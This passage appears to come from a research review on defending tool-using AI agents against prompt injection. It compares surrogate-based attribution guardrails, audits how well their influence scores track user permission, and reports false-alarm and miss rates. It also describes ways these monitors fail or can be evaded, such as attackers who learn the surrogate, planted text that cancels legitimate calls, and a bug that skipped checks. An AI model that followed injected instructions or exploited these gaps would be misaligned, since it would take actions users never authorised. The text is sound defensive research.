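For a task with ten steps and five malicious actions, the limit works out as follows.

| β + γ | Limit for one action at one step | Limit for the whole task |
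|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | over 100%, so no information |
| 6 | 0.25% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.23% |

The result assumes that the cleaning succeeds, because γ has to be positive. If β is 6 but the rewritten email still supports the malicious payment over the right action by 4, the right action's lead is only 2. The formula then gives a limit of 677%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%.

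It also assumes that the surrogate found the injection. A malicious tool result that the software didn't flag is still in the input when β is measured, so the right action may have no lead over the others.

Neither β nor γ has a measured value, so the formula can't give a probability for a real agent. Kim and colleagues argue that β is positive because the agents usually do what the user wants when there is no attack. For γ, they show that the user's request again outscores the injected span after rewriting, but they acknowledge that this isn't a direct estimate.

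M is also hard to choose. Kim and colleagues count malicious tools, but a payment to a landlord and a payment to a thief use the same tool with different arguments. Counting complete calls would distinguish them, but there could be millions. With a million possible calls and ten steps, β + γ would have to exceed 16 for the limit to fall below 100%.

The formula is most useful for showing how the agent's own judgement and the cleaning add up. The more strongly an agent prefers the right action, the less effective the cleaning needs to be.

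### Using CausalArmor in practice

Kim and colleagues advise against relying on CausalArmor alone and recommend combining it with tools that have only the permissions they need, user confirmation for high-risk actions, monitoring and rate limits. They also recommend rechecking the surrogate and the cleaning model periodically, since a mismatch between models or formatting changes can cause missed attacks or false alarms. If an attacker triggers the defence on most steps, its overhead approaches that of cleaning everything.

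They warn that the defence weakens if attackers know which surrogate it uses, and advise developers to keep the surrogate confidential or rotate it. Rotation is simplest with the margin τ set to 0, because any other value may need resetting for each new surrogate.

### Comparing the chosen tool with an expected one

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate for a narrower task. At each step, the agent also predicts which tools it is likely to need next. If it later proposes a tool that is not on that list, the software looks for external text that might have caused the change.

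The surrogate, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, compares the proposed tool with the most likely tool on the list. It scores each candidate passage by how much removing the passage reduces the proposed tool's lead. Suppose the agent expected to read a calendar but proposes sending an email. If removing a passage lowers the log-probability of the email tool by 3 per token and raises that of the calendar tool by 1, the passage scores 4. Any passage that scores above zero goes to a second model, GPT-5 mini by default, which checks whether it contains an injection. The software masks only the passages where this model finds one, and it checks the agent's new choice in the same way before running it.

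This design avoids some weaknesses of scoring a whole call. When both tool names are a single token, the score is the change in log-odds between two answers, which is the case the linear condition covers. Wang and colleagues also merge near-identical passages before scoring, so one copy doesn't hide the effect of another. But their surrogate doesn't check the arguments. If the agent chooses an expected tool, the software searches earlier tool results for text that resembles the arguments and sends the matches to the second model.

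Wang and colleagues tested the defence with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash as agents, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks that include legitimate instructions from third parties. They report low attack success rates and task completion close to that of unattacked agents. None of the agents belongs to the surrogate's model family, which is further evidence that the surrogate and agent don't need to share one. But the surrogate's errors matter less here than in CausalArmor, because a false alarm only adds another passage for the second model to read.

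### Predicting whether a call is correct

*Proxy Confidence*, by Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) of Amazon, tests surrogate scores without any cleaning step. The aim is to find an agent's wrong tool calls before they do damage, whether or not anyone is attacking. One score is how much the log-likelihood of a call's argument values falls when the user's request is removed. This is the request's leave-one-out score, computed only on the tokens for the amounts, names and dates. A low score suggests that the values didn't come from the user's request.

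The researchers labelled each call correct or wrong by running it or matching it to a reference answer, then compared the scores with these labels. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct call scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For two closed agents, surrogate likelihoods reached 0.72 to 0.77. Resampling each agent five times and measuring how often its calls matched reached only 0.57 to 0.62, because 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical. For three open-weight agents, the request score reached 0.72 to 0.79, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than for the agents' own stated confidence.

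A developer can use such scores to decide which calls a person should review. When the software accepted only the half of the calls it rated most trustworthy, the accuracy of the accepted calls rose by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Compared with an attack success rate, this is more direct evidence that a surrogate's scores contain useful information about a closed agent's actions. But the labels record whether a call was right, not which part of the input led the agent to make it, so this trial too doesn't test whether the surrogate's scores match the target's own. The method also failed on tau2-bench, a benchmark where most errors are actions the agent should have taken but didn't, so there was no action to score.

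## Matched-case audits of what the scores measure

In August 2026, Ahad and colleagues tested whether a high score for outside text means that the user didn't authorise the action, which attack success rates and labels for correct calls don't show. They found that the scores are a poor guide to whether the user authorised it.

### A payment to Alice

In the main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's result should get a high score because the agent can't make the payment without it. But the user chose Alice, and the tool only supplied her number. If an instruction planted in outside text had led the agent to pay Mallory instead, that text would also have scored highly, but the payment would have been unauthorised.

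Comparing ordinary tasks with attacks can't distinguish these two situations, because the outside text, the action and the user's permission all change together. Ahad and colleagues changed the source of the account number and the recipient separately. The table illustrates this with invented scores per token. The user's lead is the score for the user's request minus the score for the tool result.

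| Payment | Source of the account number | Score: user's request | Score: tool result | User's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Alice | User | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| To Alice | Banking tool | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| To Mallory | Banking tool | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The first two payments are identical, but the user's lead falls by 1.1 when the number comes from the tool. Changing the recipient to Mallory lowers the lead by only another 0.4. With its default margin of τ = 0, CausalArmor would flag the tool result in the second and third rows.

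### The 24 matched cases

Ahad and colleagues wrote 24 cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In one version of each case, a value that the action needs appears in the user's request, and in a second it appears in a legitimate tool result instead. The user's permission, the tool call and its effect are the same in both. A third version has an unauthorised call to the same tool, such as the payment to Mallory.

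The researchers scored these calls by teacher forcing with two open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). They found no released code for CausalArmor, so they used their own reconstruction. The results therefore apply to the published method, and the original software could give different numbers. Wang and colleagues left CausalArmor out of their comparisons partly for lack of released code.

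Moving the value to a tool result lowered the user's lead in all 24 cases with both models. The average change was −1.18 with Llama (95% confidence interval −1.28 to −1.08) and −1.01 with Gemma (−1.15 to −0.88). With Llama, the score for the user's request fell by 0.43 and the score for the relevant tool result rose by 0.75. With Gemma, the request's score fell by 0.53 and the tool result's rose by 0.48. Nearly all of this change came from the moved value, so the score correctly tracked where the value came from.

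The scores contained some information about permission. With Llama, the unauthorised action lowered the user's lead by 0.53 more than the authorised action that used the same kind of tool result. With Gemma, the difference was 0.46. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. On average, though, the harmless change of source moved the score more than the change that removed permission.

### No threshold separates the cases

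In the invented example, a developer could set τ to −0.5, so the software flags a tool result only when it outscores the user's request by more than 0.5. That would flag the payment to Mallory and allow both payments to Alice. In the real data, the scores of authorised and unauthorised actions overlap too much for this to work well.

Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that could change a decision. Their harmless set had 96 conditions, and they compared 48 authorised actions with 48 unauthorised ones. All of these come from the same 24 cases, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate cases would.

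| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conditions flagged at τ = 0 | 41 of 96 | 53 of 96 |
| Authorised actions flagged at τ = 0 | 30 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Unauthorised actions flagged at τ = 0 | 36 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Unauthorised actions caught with no harmless condition flagged | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With the threshold set to avoid every false alarm, the rule missed 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. For Gemma, the threshold with the best overall balance caught only one more unauthorised action and flagged seven harmless conditions.

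The researchers chose the unauthorised calls and had the models score them. No agent had to follow an injected instruction, so the results aren't detection rates for real attacks. An agent that follows an injected instruction may depend on it more strongly than a scorer does when someone else has written the call. This could partly explain why so few attacks succeeded in the CausalArmor trials even though the matched cases were hard to separate.

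### False alarms on ordinary tasks

The 24 cases were built to isolate one change, so they can't show how often legitimate actions depend on tools. Ahad and colleagues therefore also examined 29 privileged decisions from 25 ordinary benchmark tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. When the user had stated the value the action needed, the user's request outscored the outside text 75% of the time. When the agent had to find the value with a tool, it did so only 17% of the time.

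The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points. Tasks carried out by GPT-4o (83% against 44%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62% against 40%) showed the same pattern less strongly, and for both agents the interval includes zero.

The pattern is a problem for CausalArmor, which assumes that, without an attack, the user's request outscores every tool result for a privileged action. That assumption is reasonable when the request contains all the details, but people often leave some for the agent to look up. The pattern probably helps explain why the reconstruction triggered cleaning in 18 of 26 decisions without an attack.

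### Two different errors

A surrogate-based guardrail can be wrong because the surrogate's scores don't match what influenced the target, as in the earlier example of a surrogate trained to ignore instructions in emails. Replaying the decision on the target can reveal this error.

The payment to Alice involves a different error, which would occur even with a perfect surrogate. The target can't guess Alice's account number either, so its own scores would also show a strong dependence on the tool result, as would replaying the target without that result. The score correctly measures influence, and the error is to use it to judge whether the payment was permitted.

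The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the target's own scores for the payment to Alice are 0.5 for the user's request and 0.8 for the tool result. A surrogate that wrongly gives the tool result 0.2 would let the payment through, which is the right decision. A low false-alarm rate is therefore not evidence that a surrogate's scores match the target's. The audit can't measure that match because the researchers had no scores from a closed target to compare with.

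### How much the choice of scorer mattered

Llama and Gemma gave the same main result in every case, although they come from different companies and Llama has about six times as many parameters. A developer would face the same basic problem with either model as the surrogate.

They agreed less about individual cases and actions.

| Comparison | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which moving the value lowered the user's lead | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
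| Cases in which moving the value changed the decision at τ = 0 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action looked worse than the authorised one | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which moving the value had a larger effect than removing permission | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Average change when the value moved, adding a Slack user | −1.49 | −0.70 |
| Average change when the value moved, adding a calendar participant | −1.31 | −1.55 |

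Of the four actions, adding a Slack user had the largest average change with Llama and the smallest with Gemma. The unauthorised action also looked worse more consistently with Gemma than with Llama, so the choice of surrogate model affects which cases a guardrail flags.

At τ = 0, the share of actions flagged was higher for unauthorised actions than for authorised ones, by 18.75 percentage points with Gemma and 12.5 points with Llama. The confidence intervals overlap, and Gemma also flagged more harmless conditions, so these results don't establish that Gemma is the better surrogate. They also give no reason to expect a larger surrogate to solve the problem. In ActGuard, Wang and colleagues compared five surrogates for finding malicious text and found that performance didn't rise steadily with size.

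### What a false alarm costs

The best argument for CausalArmor is that a flag triggers cleaning instead of a refusal. The cleaning model should keep Alice's account number, and the agent can then propose the same payment again. In the original trials by Kim and colleagues, agents using CausalArmor still completed most of the ordinary tasks they could complete without a defence.

In this design, the influence score only determines which text the cleaning model examines. The cleaning model then has to distinguish Alice's account number from an instruction to pay Mallory. A false alarm adds delay and some risk, since one wrong digit in the rewritten number could spoil the payment. A developer who blocked every flagged action instead would refuse 30 of the 48 authorised actions with Llama and 35 with Gemma.

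The division of labour is clearer in ActGuard, where a second model judges any text that the surrogate picks out. That model is told to treat some text as harmless, for example a bill that gives an account number for payment.

The quality of that judgment strongly affects how many tasks the agent completes. Wang and colleagues tried several models as the judge, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, 87.5% of the passages it marked as malicious really were, and the agent completed 47.5% of users' tasks under attack. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the figures were 69.0% and 24.0%. Attack success was about 2% in both cases, so the poorer judge's false alarms prevented the agent from completing many tasks and added almost no security. False alarms do more damage in ActGuard than in CausalArmor because ActGuard masks the marked passages instead of rewriting them.

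### Tests of AttriGuard and AgentWatcher

The rewriting in *AttriGuard* should leave Alice's account number in place, so the agent should make the same payment when it runs again. But on the 24 matched cases, AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions no more often than authorised ones. The results for each stage show why.

| Stage | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 240 | 240 |
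| Passed automatically because the new run made the same call | 70 | 138 |
| Went to a second model for review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked after review | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The review was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. Ahad and colleagues don't establish why the new run repeated so many unauthorised calls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall blocking runs from 36 points lower for unauthorised calls to 15 points higher.

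AttriGuard did better when the researchers let the agent finish its work. They ran 14 ordinary tasks repeatedly with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The authorised outcome occurred in 38 runs without AttriGuard and 47 with it, a difference that may be due to chance.

After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 cases, but it never achieved the authorised outcome after any of the nine blocks on authorised calls. Ahad and colleagues also found that, in the version they tested, a block in some circumstances caused AttriGuard to skip its check on the next set of tool calls. This left 18 of 168 privileged calls unchecked, and two of those 18 had the unauthorised effect. A small change to the code restored the check.

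The audit also covered AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds influential text and uses a language model to judge it against written rules. When the outside text was consistent with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions. The text may have been suspicious, but the user still wanted the authorised actions. Since a flag cancels the pending call, an attacker might be able to disrupt legitimate work just by planting suspicious text. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16% to 0%, but task completion also fell from 60% to 28%.

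### Checking permission separately

A permission check needs a rule about who may decide what. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as planted content that tries to influence a decision its source isn't authorised to determine. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the shop's order record as the basis for the refund. The record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a claim for $1,074.99.

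If the agent refunds $1,074.99, removing the buyer's evidence should make that amount much less likely, and if it refunds $899.99, removing the order record should have the same effect. Both sources could get equally high scores, but the first refund is unauthorised only because of the user's instruction about the order record. A developer could use a surrogate to find which source determined each argument of the call, then check whether the user allowed that source to determine it.

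Permission can also be partial. *AttriGuard* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The user has allowed the page's language to determine which of them gets the email, but has not allowed the page to add Carol. *AttriGuard* excludes requests that hand over control completely, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", because anyone who can edit the file can then add a task.

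Checking only whether a source is trusted isn't enough either. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, a trustworthy source, but the user never authorised that recipient. In 50 test cases of this kind, a source-only check let every wrong value through.

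A stricter check, which required each value to appear word for word in the user's request, blocked all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, because the users had referred to people or servers by other names. It would reject the payment to Alice for a similar reason. Ameur and colleagues' system, IntentFlow, uses a directory to translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses, and handled all 100 tasks correctly. In these tests, though, the researchers supplied the list of what each user had authorised and compiled the directory by hand. In a separate test on server addresses, IntentFlow blocked every attack but allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests.

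Some requests don't name a value. *Standing, Not Truth* discusses a user who asks an agent to add one software package without saying which. The name can only come from the catalogue, so a rule requiring the user to supply it would make the task impossible. Here the permission check has to let the catalogue supply the name while still limiting what the agent may choose.

Any check that blocks actions needs testing on legitimate requests as well as attacks. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and requiring a guardrail to keep allowing them after every change. In that study, one guardrail that used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model blocked every forbidden effect but rejected some lawful requests in every run. The test set for a guardrail that uses surrogate scores should include payments to people the user named, whose account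 numbers the agent has to look up.
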